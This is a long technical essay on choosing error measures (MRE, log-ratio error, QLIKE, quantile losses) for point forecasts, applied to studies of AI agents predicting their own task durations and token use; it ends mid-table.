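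Financial forecasters use a measure called QLIKE to evaluate predictions of volatility. For a prediction x and an actual value y, its expected value depends on x only through (mean of y)/x + ln x, which is lowest when x equals the mean of y. QLIKE has no units, so large tasks do not outweigh small ones as they do with squared error.

This freedom helps to settle a disagreement about whether to report several measures. Kolassa, in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), writes that it usually makes no sense to judge one point forecast by several measures. Gneiting accepts the practice if all the measures are consistent for the same quantity. His condition seems the better rule, since it allows two measures that are both consistent for the median but rules out, for example, judging one set of estimates by both MMRE and squared error.

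### The case for the mode

The derivation for MRE also proves the main result in Jørgensen and colleagues' defence of MMRE, because e^(μ − σ²) is the mode of a lognormal distribution. On this view, MMRE is sound, and it led to the wrong choice of model in the simulations because it was used with the wrong target.

It wasn't obvious that MRE rewards estimating the mode when outcomes are lognormal. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* states that models fitted to minimise MAPE "do not predict a simple statistic". In 2019, Jørgensen wrote that the answer MRE rewards was not connected to any intuitive or commonly used kind of effort estimate. Three years later, he co-authored the paper that identified it as the mode. According to R-bloggers, Kolassa had already noted the lognormal result in 2016.

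The defence is somewhat persuasive, because many people mean the most likely value when they give an estimate, and the lognormal is a reasonable model of effort.

But the result depends on the shape of the distribution. Durations are also often modeled with a gamma distribution, which is right-skewed too. With a shape parameter of 2 and a median of 60 minutes, it looks broadly like a lognormal, with one hump and a long right tail. Its mode is about 36 minutes, but the best answer under MRE is about 25. A forecaster who reported the mode would score worse on average than one who reported a number almost a third lower.

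The product of two dice, which Jørgensen uses to illustrate the different kinds of estimate, is an even simpler counterexample. The mean product is 12.25, the median is 10, and the most frequent products are 6 and 12. By calculation, the constant guess with the lowest MMRE is 4, which is none of these.

Heinrich proved in 2014 that the mode is not elicitable if the distribution can have any density, meaning that no error measure rewards predicting the mode for all such distributions. The proof used distributions with a tall, extremely thin spike that contains almost none of the probability. The spike is the mode, but an observer could watch any number of runs without seeing one land near it. The proof left open whether the mode is elicitable for the smoother distributions found in practice.

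*Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) showed that the mode isn't elicitable even if every distribution is continuous and has a single peak. The proof uses distributions that are almost flat. Suppose one task is almost equally likely to take any time between 20 and 100 minutes, with a barely visible peak at 30, and a second task is the same except that its peak is at 90. A measure that elicits the mode must give the lower expected penalty to the answer 30 for the first task and to 90 for the second. But the two distributions can be as close as one likes, so in the limit both answers must have the same expected penalty. Repeating this argument for every interval shows that the measure must give the same penalty whatever the forecaster answers, which makes it useless.

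Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that the mode also cannot, in general, be calculated from a few elicitable quantities.

Whether a quantity is elicitable depends on which distributions are possible, so these theorems do not contradict Jørgensen and colleagues. If only lognormals are possible, MRE elicits the mode. But the evaluator then has to be right that every task's distribution is lognormal, whereas absolute error elicits the median of any distribution with a finite mean.

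The mode is also awkward to plan with. Ten runs of the 60-minute task will take about 16.5 hours on average, but ten times the mode is only 3.7 hours. Jørgensen (2014), in *Fallacies and Biases when Adding Effort Estimates*, warns that adding up most likely values can seriously underestimate the total. Of the 44 software companies in the accompanying survey, only two made clear what their estimates meant and also had a proper method for adding them.

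People who ask for the most likely value may not get it either. Rose (2001), in *A Case Against 'Most Likely'*, recalls that in early risk analysis for oil and gas exploration, "most likely" meant "some perceived intermediate outcome". An evaluator who asks for the most likely duration and uses MMRE would penalise anyone who understood the phrase in this looser way.

### Bias has a target too

Studies often report bias, which is how much estimates were too high or too low on average, and measures of bias have the same problem. Jørgensen proposes that any such measure should be zero when the estimates of the requested quantity are perfect. A common measure, the average of (y − x)/y, fails this test whether the requested quantity is the mean, the median or the mode.

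Jørgensen demonstrated this with the hypothetical software project introduced earlier. In a simulation of 10,000 runs of the project, perfect estimates of each quantity gave these results:

| Estimate | Measured bias |
|---|---|
| Mode, 162 hours | 12% too low |
| Median, 209 hours | 14% too high |
| Mean, 236 hours | 28% too high |

The estimate with no measured bias was about 185 hours, which is not the mode, the median or the mean. The distortion grows with uncertainty. If a task's duration is lognormal, perfect estimates of its mean look too high by e^(σ²) − 1, which is 172% for the 60-minute task. An estimator who knows how bias is measured can remove this apparent bias by estimating too low.

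Dividing by the estimate fixes the problem for the mean. The average of (y − x)/x is zero for perfect estimates of the mean, as is the average of the plain difference, y − x. For estimates of the median, the evaluator can use the median error instead of the average, and the errors can be in hours, relative to the actual value or relative to the estimate. In the journal version of this work, *Improved Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, Jørgensen (2023) recommends avoiding one commonly used measure altogether.

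There is no practical measure of bias for estimates of the mode. An evaluator could check how often the estimates exceed the actual values, but would need to know how often unbiased estimates would. That share depends on σ, and is about 31% for Jørgensen's project and 16% for the 60-minute task. Evaluators rarely know σ well enough to use this check.

How often good estimates turn out too high depends on whether they are estimates of the mean, the median or the mode. Perfect estimates of the mean are too high more than half the time on a right-skewed task, and 69% of the time on the 60-minute task. In the study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, two of the agents gave estimates that were too high 63% and 66% of the time. Perfect estimates of the mean would be too high that often if σ were about 0.7 or 0.8, so these percentages alone don't show that the two agents were badly calibrated. But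 the third agent's estimates were too high 83% of the time, which perfect estimates of the mean would match only if σ were about 1.9.

### What "how long will it take you?" asks for

Garikaparthi asked models how many seconds they themselves would need to complete each task, but did not specify whether to give the mean, median or mode. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's basic question, "how long will this task take you?", does not specify this either. *BRIDGE* (2026) asked models for "a point estimate" of how many minutes a human expert would need. Its prompts included example tasks to calibrate the answers and required a structured justification, but a "point estimate" is only a single number, which could be any of the three.

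Software developers mean different things by an estimate. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen had 423 developers estimate four tasks and then choose the description closest to what they had meant. For 37% it was the effort needed if there were few or no problems, and for 27% it was the most likely effort. Only 5% meant the median, and 9% meant a number they were unlikely to exceed. The other 22% meant something else or found it hard to say. The answers varied just as much among 166 developers at a single company.

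Asking people about probabilities reveals a similar spread. In the same paper, 42 companies estimated the effort for a complex system and then gave the probability of exceeding their own estimate. The probability was above 80% for 36% of the companies and 40% or less for 13%. A company in the first group expected to overrun, so an evaluator who treated its estimate as a median would wrongly call it overconfident.

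Language models learned the word "estimate" largely from text by people who use it in all these ways, so there is little reason to expect them to use it with one meaning. Instead of asking for an "estimate", an evaluator can describe the quantity in terms of runs. Each of the following requests should first define the time, for example as the minutes from when the agent receives the task until its session ends.

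| Quantity | Improved request | Matching measure | 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | "Give a number of minutes such that your run is equally likely to take more or less time." | Absolute error | 60 |
| Mean | "If 1,000 copies of you each did this task separately, how many minutes would they take on average? Include the rare, very long runs." | Squared error or QLIKE | 99 |
| Mode (approximate) | "Choose the ten-minute window in which your run is most likely to finish, and give its midpoint." | Share of runs within five minutes of the answer | 23 |
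| 90th percentile | "Give a number of minutes that only one run in ten would exceed." | Absolute error, with each minute of underestimate counted nine times | 216 |

The request for the mode uses a window because the midpoint of the window most likely to contain the actual time is elicitable, although the exact mode isn't. The window's width should suit the task, since ten minutes would be far too wide for tasks that take a few seconds.

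Even with clearer wording, an agent may not understand the difference between the mean, the median and the mode. An evaluator can check by asking for each in a separate session, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. If a task's duration is uncertain and right-skewed, the mean should be clearly higher than the median, and the mode should be lower than the median. If the agent gives about the same number each time, it probably isn't distinguishing between them, and the evaluator can't assume that its answer to "how long will it take you?" is specifically the mean, the median or the mode.

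For estimates that already exist, the evaluator has to infer whether they represent the mean, the median or the mode. Jørgensen suggests looking at the instructions, the purpose of the estimate or, for a statistical model, the error that its developers minimised when fitting it. For example, a model fitted by least squares estimates the mean, so squared error suits it. When an agent is simply asked how long a task will take, there is no such clue, so an evaluator who reports the error of its answer should state which quantity they took the answer to be.

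## Log-ratio error

An evaluator who takes an agent's answer as a median can judge it by absolute error, but long tasks then dominate the average. Log-ratio error also suits the median, and it gives short and long tasks equal weight. It is the natural logarithm of the estimate divided by the actual value:

ln(x / y)

If a task takes 60 minutes, an estimate of 180 minutes has a log-ratio error of ln 3, about 1.10, and an estimate of 20 minutes has an error of ln(1/3), about −1.10. Both estimates are off by a factor of three, so their errors differ only in sign.

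Since ln(estimate / actual) = ln(estimate) − ln(actual), the log-ratio error is an ordinary error on a logarithmic scale, so the usual ways of summarising errors still work.

### From logarithms back to factors

A log-ratio error of 1.10 is hard to picture, so evaluators usually summarise the logarithms and then raise e to the result, which gives a factor. The table does this for Alice, who predicted three times the actual time on all three of her tasks, and for Bob, who predicted 20 minutes for tasks that took 5, 20 and 80 minutes. The last column is for someone who always predicts the true median of the 60-minute task (lognormal, σ = 1), over very many runs.

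| Summary of ln(x / y) | Meaning as a factor | Alice | Bob | True median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | geometric mean of x / y (geometric bias) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | the middle value of x / y | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute value | typical miss, in either direction | 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Median absolute value | half of the estimates miss by less | 3 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Root mean square | typical miss, with extra weight on large ones | 3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

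Log ratios have to be averaged before they are converted back to ordinary ratios. Bob's ratios of estimate to actual are 4, 1 and 1/4, and their plain average is 1.75, which would suggest that he overestimates by 75%. The average of their logarithms is zero, which correctly indicates no bias.

The phrase "off by a factor of" also needs a definition, because the factor depends on how the log-ratio errors are summarized. For a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the 60-minute task, the typical factor is 2.0 using the median absolute value, 2.2 using the mean absolute value and 2.7 using the root mean square. Bob beats Alice on the mean absolute value but loses to her on the median absolute value and, narrowly, on the root mean square.

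Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report the bias and typical miss of agents' forecasts of their own runtimes. The bias is the geometric mean of the ratio of forecast to actual runtime, and the typical miss is the exponential of the mean absolute log-ratio. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too high by a factor of about 3 and typically missed by a factor of 3.8. The bias and typical miss were 1.4 and 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra, and 1.3 and 2.6 for Fable 5.1.

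### Bias and spread

The root mean square has one advantage over the other summaries, which is that its square splits exactly into two parts:

mean of squared errors = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

The mean error is the bias, and the variance measures how much the errors scatter around it. Alice's mean squared log-ratio error of 1.21 is all bias, while Bob's 1.28 is all scatter. Separating bias from scatter shows how much of the error a constant correction would remove.

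The published figures for the three agents allow a rough version of this split. If the log-ratio errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is between 1.15 and 1.3 for all three agents. Bias then makes up nearly half of Sol's mean squared error, but only about 5% of Astra's and Fable's. Dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three would reduce its typical miss from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6, roughly level with Fable's. The bell curve seems a fair assumption for Sol at least, since it implies that 82% of Sol's forecasts would be too high, and 83% were.

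Scatter is harder to interpret because it includes both the unpredictability of the tasks, which no forecaster can remove, and the forecaster's failure to tell long tasks from short ones. Bob's scatter comes from that failure, but one could not tell this from the variance alone.

### Choosing and fitting models

Tofallis's 2015 journal article *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* examined log-ratio error as a replacement for MAPE. On simulated data in which each actual value was a true value multiplied by a random factor, the log ratio was far better than MAPE for choosing between models.

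In the earlier example, one model predicts the true median effort, one predicts half of it and one predicts double. MMRE was lowest for the model that predicts half, but the root mean square log-ratio error is lowest for the model that predicts the true median, at 0.60, and is the same for the other two, at 0.92.

The simulations used multiplicative errors, which suit a log ratio best, so they don't establish that it is better everywhere. If forecasts missed by about five minutes whether the task took ten minutes or ten hours, the log ratio would depend almost entirely on the short tasks, and absolute error would make better use of the data. However, agents' errors look much more proportional to task duration than fixed in minutes.

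Tofallis also proved that a regression model that minimises squared log-ratio error predicts the geometric mean of the actual values. Average squared error is lowest at the mean, so the logarithm of the best prediction is the mean of the logarithms of the actual values. Raising e to that mean gives the geometric mean.

When a task's duration is lognormal, its geometric mean equals its median, so the best prediction for the 60-minute task is 60 minutes. The two can differ for other distributions. If a task is equally likely to take 10, 20 or 90 minutes, the geometric mean is about 26 minutes and the median is 20. An evaluator who wants predictions of the median should therefore average the absolute log-ratio errors rather than their squares.

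### Percentages without the tilt

Log-ratio errors can also be expressed as percentages, which are more familiar than factors, without MAPE's bias toward low estimates. *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio* (Morley, Brito and Welling, 2018) proposes two such measures for forecasts of electron flux in Earth's radiation belts. Electron flux, like agents' runtimes, ranges over several orders of magnitude.

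Their measure of accuracy, median symmetric accuracy, is

100 · (e^m − 1), where m is the median of |ln(x / y)|

Median symmetric accuracy is the median miss, with each miss expressed as a percentage of the estimate or the actual value, whichever is smaller. Alice scores 200% and Bob 300%. Morley and colleagues tested the metric on artificial forecasts that were all double the true value, all half of it, or a random mixture of the two. Median symmetric accuracy was 100% in all three cases, while MAPE was 100% for the doubled forecasts, 50% for the halved ones and 74% for the mixture.

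Their measure of bias, symmetric signed percentage bias, applies the same conversion to the median of ln(x / y) and keeps its sign. Alice's bias is +200%, and someone whose estimates were always a third of the actual value would have −200%. An ordinary percentage error can't go below −100%, but here −100% means that the typical estimate was half the actual value.

Median symmetric accuracy and symmetric bias both use medians, so one bad forecast barely affects them. Morley and colleagues applied them to daily forecasts of electrons at the altitude of geosynchronous satellites, one of which was a huge overestimate. Excluding that day cut MAPE from about 263,000% to 276%, but median symmetric accuracy only from 180% to 178%. Without that day, the mean percentage error was still +211%, while the symmetric bias was −15%, because most of the forecasts were slightly low and a few were far too high.

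Median symmetric accuracy is robust to outliers, which is useful if they come from faulty measurements but not if they reflect real events. If a timer failed, the evaluator should ignore the result. But an agent that gets stuck in a loop for nine hours really did take nine hours, and that time cost money. An agent whose predictions are off by a factor of 1.5 on 60% of its tasks and by a factor of 1,000 on the rest has a median symmetric accuracy of 50%, the same as an agent that is always off by a factor of 1.5. The mean absolute value or the root mean square of the log ratios would distinguish the two agents.

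It is also possible to skip the conversion altogether. Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Mean relative error and standard relative deviation*, point out that a difference in natural logarithms already is a relative difference:

ln(x / y) = (x − y) / L

The log-ratio error equals the difference between the estimate and the actual value divided by their logarithmic mean, an average that always lies between them. An estimate of 66 minutes for a task that took 60 is 10% too high relative to the actual value and 9.1% too high relative to the estimate. Its log-ratio error is 0.095, or 9.5%. Log-ratio percentages can also be added, so if an estimate is 10% above the plan and the plan is 20% above the actual value, the estimate is exactly 30% above the actual value. With ordinary percentages, it would be 32% above.

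On this reading, the log-sd of a task is a typical percentage deviation from its geometric mean. The robot-assisted prostate operation has σ = 0.27, so its duration typically deviates by 27%. Chatfield and colleagues call the average log-ratio error the "mean relative error", which can be confused with the MRE used in software engineering.

A log-ratio error can be read directly as a percentage only when it is small. An estimate that is double the actual value has a log-ratio error of 69%, and one that is ten times too high has an error of 230%. Chatfield and colleagues acknowledge that log-ratio errors stop matching familiar percentages at about this point, and suggest converting a large log-sd to a factor. Agents' estimates are typically off by a factor of about three, so their errors are clearer when expressed as factors.

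### Zeros

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so log-ratio error can't be computed if either the estimate or the actual value is zero. Every run takes some time, but an agent that must answer in whole minutes may estimate 0 for a 20-second task, and a count, such as the number of web searches, can actually be zero.

The log-ratio is undefined when either number is zero, so a common fix is to add one to both. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for models' predictions of how many people completed various educational programmes each year, because the actual count was zero in 209 of 608 cases. One is a natural choice for counts of people, but for durations it makes the error depend on the unit. If an agent estimates two minutes for a one-minute task, the ratio after adding one is 1.5 in minutes, 1.98 in seconds and 1.02 in hours.

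Morley and colleagues prefer to raise every value below the measurement threshold to that threshold, so that the metric doesn't penalize differences the instrument can't detect. For a timer accurate to one second, an estimate of zero would become one second. They warn that this makes forecasts look too accurate when a large share of the values are near zero, since a constant guess of zero would score very well. For runtimes, the problem rarely arises if the evaluator asks for seconds or allows decimals.

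### Small tasks and large ones

Log-ratio error treats an estimate of two minutes for a one-minute task the same as an estimate of 20 hours for a ten-hour task, because both are double the actual duration. This may be suitable for measuring how well an agent predicts its own speed. It is unsuitable for someone who has reserved an expensive machine for the longer task, since an error of ten hours matters much more to them than an error of one minute.

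There is also a middle way between treating these two misses as equal and counting the larger one 600 times as much, as absolute error does. Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, began this work at the US Census Bureau, where population estimates have to cover places of very different sizes. Coleman's penalty, in the notation used here, is

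|x − y|^p · y^q

with p positive, q negative and p + q greater than zero. For the same relative error, the penalty then grows with the size of the task. With p = 1 and q = −1/2, the ten-hour miss counts about 24 times as much as the one-minute miss.

Coleman thinks statisticians should base p and q on the judgments of the person who will use the predictions, rather than choose the values themselves. They should show that person various misses, such as 30 minutes on a two-hour task, and ask how acceptable each one is on a scale from 0% to 100%. The penalty is 100 minus the rating, and a linear regression of its logarithm on the logarithms of the miss and the actual value gives p and q. If p + q is zero or less, either the formula doesn't fit or the person doesn't consider the same relative miss worse on a large task than on a small one.

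The approach is sensible, but this formula has part of MRE's flaw because it divides by a power of the actual value. With p = 1 and q = −1/2, the best answer for the 60-minute task is about 36 minutes. The absolute difference between square roots, |√x − √y|, avoids this problem and also works at zero. It gives the ten-hour miss the same 24-fold weight, but the best answer is the median, since the square root is an increasing function.

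### Totals

Estimates with low log-ratio errors can still add up to a budget that is far too small. For 100 independent tasks like the 60-minute task, a forecaster who minimises log-ratio error will predict a total of 6,000 minutes, but the expected total is about 9,900. The chance that all 100 tasks fit into 6,000 minutes is well below one in a thousand.

Estimates can have a median log-ratio error of zero and still underestimate the total time because, as Bernhardsson (2019) writes in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, "Means add, but medians do not". In the data set of software projects he found online, the median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, so the median log-ratio error would show no bias. The mean ratio was 1.81. If all the estimates had been the same size, the projects together would have overrun by 81%.

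The shortfall can be smaller. Jørgensen calculated from past errors on 42 software projects and 440 smaller programming tasks that adding up medians would give totals about 21% and 14% too low, respectively. The shortfall is 39% in the example of 100 tasks because σ = 1 is a lot of uncertainty.

A forecaster can correct the total by converting each median into a mean. For a lognormal task, the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), which is 1.65 when σ = 1. Because σ varies between tasks, no single multiplier suits them all. In Bernhardsson's example, three tasks each have a median of one week, with σ values of 0.5, 1 and 2. Their means are 1.13, 1.65 and 7.39 weeks, so the least certain task accounts for nearly three quarters of the expected total.

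The conversion is also very sensitive to rare, extremely long runs. When Bernhardsson fitted a heavier-tailed distribution to the logarithms of his data, the mean was infinite. He calls his model "a big if", and real projects are eventually cancelled, which keeps the actual mean finite. But the result shows that a good fit on the logarithmic scale guarantees little about the mean. For estimating a total, such as a monthly token bill, it is safer to ask for means and judge them by squared error or QLIKE, the relative measure that also favors predicting the mean.

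Log-ratio error is the right choice for comparing forecasters if all the values are positive, errors grow roughly in proportion to task size, and overestimating by a given factor matters about as much as underestimating by the same factor, whatever the task size. Most comparisons of agents' self-predictions meet these conditions. But when an estimate feeds directly into a decision with known prices, an evaluator can measure the money lost, which is better than any general-purpose metric.

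### When overruns and idle time have different prices

Coleman's formula treats a ten-minute overestimate and a ten-minute underestimate as equally bad, and log-ratio error does the same for estimates of double and half the actual time. Coleman admits that this symmetry isn't always appropriate and gives the example of William Tell, for whom an arrow one inch above the apple is a much smaller loss than one an inch below it.

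Suppose a team has to reserve a machine for an agent before the run starts. Every reserved minute that the agent doesn't use wastes $1. Every minute beyond the reservation costs $4 more than it would have cost if the team had reserved it. With a reservation of x minutes and an actual duration of y, the loss is

- 4 · (y − x) dollars if the run takes longer than the reservation
- 1 · (x − y) dollars if it takes less time

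To find the best reservation, consider adding one more minute. The extra minute saves $4 if the run would have overrun and wastes $1 otherwise. It is worth adding as long as four times the probability of an overrun exceeds the probability of finishing in time. The two sides balance when the chance of finishing in time is 80%, so the team should reserve the 80th percentile. In general, if an overrun costs a per minute and idle time costs b, the best reservation is the quantile at

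a / (a + b)

With equal prices this is 1/2, the median. For the 60-minute task, the average results over very many runs are as follows:

| Reservation | Minutes reserved | Overrun | Idle | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 22 | 78 min | 1 min | $314 |
| Median | 60 | 53 min | 14 min | $227 |
| Mean | 99 | 38 min | 38 min | $189 |
| 80th percentile | 139 | 28 min | 68 min | $179 |

The mode, which is the best estimate under MMRE, loses the most money here. If the prices were reversed, at $4 for idle time and $1 for overruns, the best reservation would be the 20th percentile, about 26 minutes. A low estimate would then be correct because idle time would cost the team more than overruns.

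Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, shows that quantiles are the best answers for a class of loss functions, of which this is the simplest. For example, if the team measured the miss as |ln(x / y)| but still weighted an underestimate four times as heavily as an overestimate, the best answer would still be the 80th percentile. The rule doesn't cover fixed penalties. If the provider stops the run when the reservation ends and all the work is lost, the loss jumps, and the team has to calculate the expected loss for each possible reservation.

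Jørgensen suggests the median for planning and the 85th percentile for budgeting. If the aim is to minimise expected cost, using the 85th percentile implies that an overrun costs between five and six times as much as an equal amount left over. A company with a different cost ratio would need a different percentile.

Shops face the same problem when deciding how much stock to order, since unsold goods and missed sales rarely cost the same. *Asymmetric loss function in product level sales forecasting* derived a cost function from this problem and used it to fit prediction models to real sales data. When the two costs differed, these models led to lower losses than models fitted with a symmetric measure.

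It would be unfair to judge an estimate by a loss function the forecaster didn't know about. *Mincer–Zarnowitz quantile and expectile regressions for forecast evaluations under aysmmetric loss functions* argues that the measure of accuracy should match the loss function the forecaster used. An agent that gave its median estimate when asked "how long will this take you?" would look badly biased under the four-to-one weighting, even though it had answered a reasonable question well.

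The team can still use such an agent's estimates if it multiplies each one by the value that 80% of the ratios of actual to estimated time on similar past tasks stay below. For a forecaster who always reports the true median of the 60-minute task, this multiplier is about 2.3, so the team would reserve 139 minutes when the estimate is 60.

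## What agents' predictions of their own time and tokens show

Multiplying an agent's estimates by a fixed factor works only if its errors on new tasks resemble its errors on past ones. Three studies from 2026, two on time and one on tokens, give an idea of the size and direction of these errors. They report error in different ways, so a reader has to rescore the results before comparing them.

### Tasks that take seconds

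Garikaparthi gave four language models 68 tasks that each needed only one response, such as writing a haiku, summarising a report or finding a memory leak. Before each task, the model estimated how long it would need. A timer then measured the time from the request to the end of the response, which was usually between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5 and GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers, and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, ran locally.

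| Model | Median of x / y | Mean of x / y |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 2.66 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 1.48 |

Only GPT-5 and GPT-4o overestimated by four to seven times, although the paper's summary says this of the estimates in general. The two small models' typical estimates were too low. The mean doesn't show this because a few estimates that are many times too high can outweigh a majority that are too low.

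The wording of the question may have raised the estimates. It gave "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as example answers. A model that could not estimate its own speed and repeated the first example instead would overestimate a five-second task by a factor of six. None of Garikaparthi's follow-up experiments varied these examples.

One follow-up varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering. The median ratio was 7.8 at the minimal setting and 3.8 at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to runs taking longer at higher settings, which brought them closer to the estimates, rather than to GPT-5 predicting better.

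Another follow-up examined whether an agent can correct its own estimates. GPT-5 overestimated five tasks by a factor of 13.2 on average, then received feedback on how far off it had been on one of them. On five new tasks, the average factor fell to 2.3. Part of the improvement may be due to the change of tasks rather than the feedback, and some estimates were still two to four times too high.

Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. They were almost always right about random pairs, but in those pairs one task often took two to four times as long as the other, so the main test used 26 harder pairs. In 11 of them, the task with the higher complexity label took less time. For example, FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, which was labeled simpler, took 20.3. GPT-5 was right about only 2 of these 11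 pairs, and Garikaparthi concludes that it judges duration by apparent complexity.

GPT-5 may plausibly rely on complexity, but the evidence is weak. Someone guessing at random would do as badly as GPT-5 about 3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four models would do so by guessing is about 12%. The other three models got five or six pairs right, which is consistent with guessing. Some pairs were also nearly tied, such as one with durations of 8.3 and 8.4 seconds. Even if GPT-5 does rely on complexity, the near-perfect results on random pairs suggest that complexity is usually a good guide to duration.

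The last experiment used six tasks with several steps, such as building a web page or debugging a project, for which the models could run code and edit files. GPT-5 finished each in 41 to 75 seconds after estimating between 4 and 25 minutes. Two of GPT-4o's runs lasted about ten seconds, and its estimates for them were 11 and 15 times too high. Its other four runs lasted just over ten minutes, and three of those estimates were too low, at 40% to 80% of the actual time. Those four runs all ended between 609 and 616 seconds, so a time limit probably stopped them, and the three low estimates could be even further below the time the tasks needed. The paper describes the estimates in this experiment as 5 to 10 times off, which doesn't show that some were too high and others too low.

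### Tasks that take minutes or hours

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko studied newer agents on longer tasks. They began with ProgramBench, where an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The agents were Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent tool, and GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Each agent had to begin its output with an estimate in minutes and then do the task in the same session.

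| Agent | Mean estimate | Mean actual time | Ratio of the means | Estimates within a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 99 min | 85 min | 1.16 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 min | 17.5 min | 4.12 | 1% |

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko argue that Opus 4.8 appears much better at predicting than GPT-5.5 mostly because of luck. Both agents predicted roughly an hour and a half for most programs, and Opus 4.8 was slow enough for that to be about right. On its runs of less than 25 minutes, Opus 4.8 overestimated by about as much as GPT-5.5 did. A nearly constant guess can score well just by being close to the average, so a comparison needs a baseline.

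Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured how much the estimates rose with the actual times by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of both. A slope of 1 means the estimates grow in proportion to the actual times, and a slope of 0 means they don't change. The slopes were 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5.

Stating an estimate could influence how long an agent then works, so the later experiments used separate sessions for the estimate and the task. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated ProgramBench tasks from the description alone, then with the documentation, and finally with a chance to run the program. The extra information did not consistently reduce the error, and it made Sol's estimates longer.

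The main experiment covered the 222 tasks of AgentTime, which range from exam questions to research projects. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol all gave a median estimate of 15 minutes, although their median actual times were 13, 10 and 6 minutes, respectively. But this time the estimates were higher for tasks that took longer, with a slope of 0.89 for Fable 5.1 and Sol and 1.12 for Astra.

The two results are compatible because telling an exam question from a research project is much easier than telling which of two programs will take longer to rebuild. The agents in the main experiment were also newer, so the change may be partly due to better models.

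A slope slightly below 1 isn't a sign of poor prediction. Even a perfect forecaster would have one, because actual times include random variation that no estimate can predict. For example, if the tasks' true medians have a log-sd of 1.5 and individual runs vary around them with a log-sd of 0.5, a forecaster who always reported the true median would have a slope of 0.9.

The same effect complicates a finding about task length. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an earlier post about the project, reports that Fable's and Sol's errors were worst on short tasks and that their estimates matched reality only for tasks of several hours. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko show a similar pattern after sorting Fable 5's and Sol's tasks into four groups by how long they actually took.

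Sorting by the actual time makes almost any forecaster look as if it overestimates short tasks and underestimates long ones. Imagine many runs of the 60-minute task (lognormal, σ = 1) and a forecaster who correctly answers 60 minutes every time. The estimates will be too high by a typical factor of 3.6 in the shortest quarter of the runs and too low by the same factor in the longest quarter. The shortest runs happened to finish quickly, which the forecaster couldn't have known.

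A fairer test would sort tasks by something known in advance, and Garikaparthi's complexity labels come closer to this. OLMo3-7B's estimates were 1.8 times the actual time on easy tasks and 0.39 times the actual time on very hard ones, so at least one small model does seem to have a real tendency to overestimate easy tasks and underestimate very hard ones.

The size of the bias also depends on which tasks the researchers choose. The earlier post put Sol's overestimate at a factor of seven, while the later paper put it at about three for the same model after the task suite had changed. Anyone who wants a multiplier for correcting an agent's estimates should therefore calculate it from tasks like their own.

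### Tokens for fixing bugs

Bai and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects. Eight models, working as coding agents, inspected the code, divided the work into stages and predicted how many input and output tokens they would use. Each model made three predictions per bug. In separate sessions, it tried to fix the bug four times, and its actual token use is the average of those attempts.

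The highest correlation between predicted and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. The highest for input tokens was 0.38, for Kimi K2. All eight models mostly predicted too few tokens. The shortfall was greatest for input tokens, where predictions stayed within a narrow range even when actual use reached millions.

The prompt could have caused this, because it contained a worked example with an answer of 1,268,500 tokens. When Bai and colleagues removed the example to check, only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed the instructions reliably. Their underestimates grew and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example had been improving the predictions of at least these two models.

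The averaging method can't explain much of the shortfall either. If a model correctly predicted the median, its prediction would be only about 6% below the mean of several runs, given the variation that Bai and colleagues found.

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) looked for better ways to predict token use by running one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five bugs from the same collection, varying the description of each bug and the amount of reasoning. Predicting the cost of a new bug from the other four gave a typical error of 161%. One trial run on the new bug, costing 11 cents, reduced this to 36%. The correlation for individual runs rose from 0.08 to 0.72, which Smékal compares with 0.04 to 0.39 for the agents in the earlier study.

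That comparison favors the trial run, which measures the same task whose cost it predicts. The trial will often have fixed the bug already, so it is useful mainly for work that someone will repeat. There were also only five bugs, with median costs from $0.11 to $1.16, so even rough estimates of each one's cost could produce a fairly high correlation.

Smékal's repeated runs help show how accurate a prediction could be. Across runs with the same description and settings, costs varied by a typical factor of 1.34, which is a standard deviation of about 0.29 in the natural log of cost. If costs are lognormal, even a prediction equal to the true median would be off by a factor of more than about 1.2 on half of all runs.

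Ouyang and colleagues tried Bai and colleagues' self-prediction method on six other models, including GPT-5.4. The average miss in tokens doesn't show whether these models also underestimate their token use. TokenCast's predictions before a run started were worse than those of the best competing method in 15 of 24 combinations of model and task set. Its advantage came later, as it received more information from each run.

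### The same factor, very different scores

GPT-5's typical time estimate was 6.11 times too high. Bai and colleagues did not publish a typical ratio for tokens, so the token rows in this table are hypothetical.

| Prediction | x / y | MRE | Size of log-ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|
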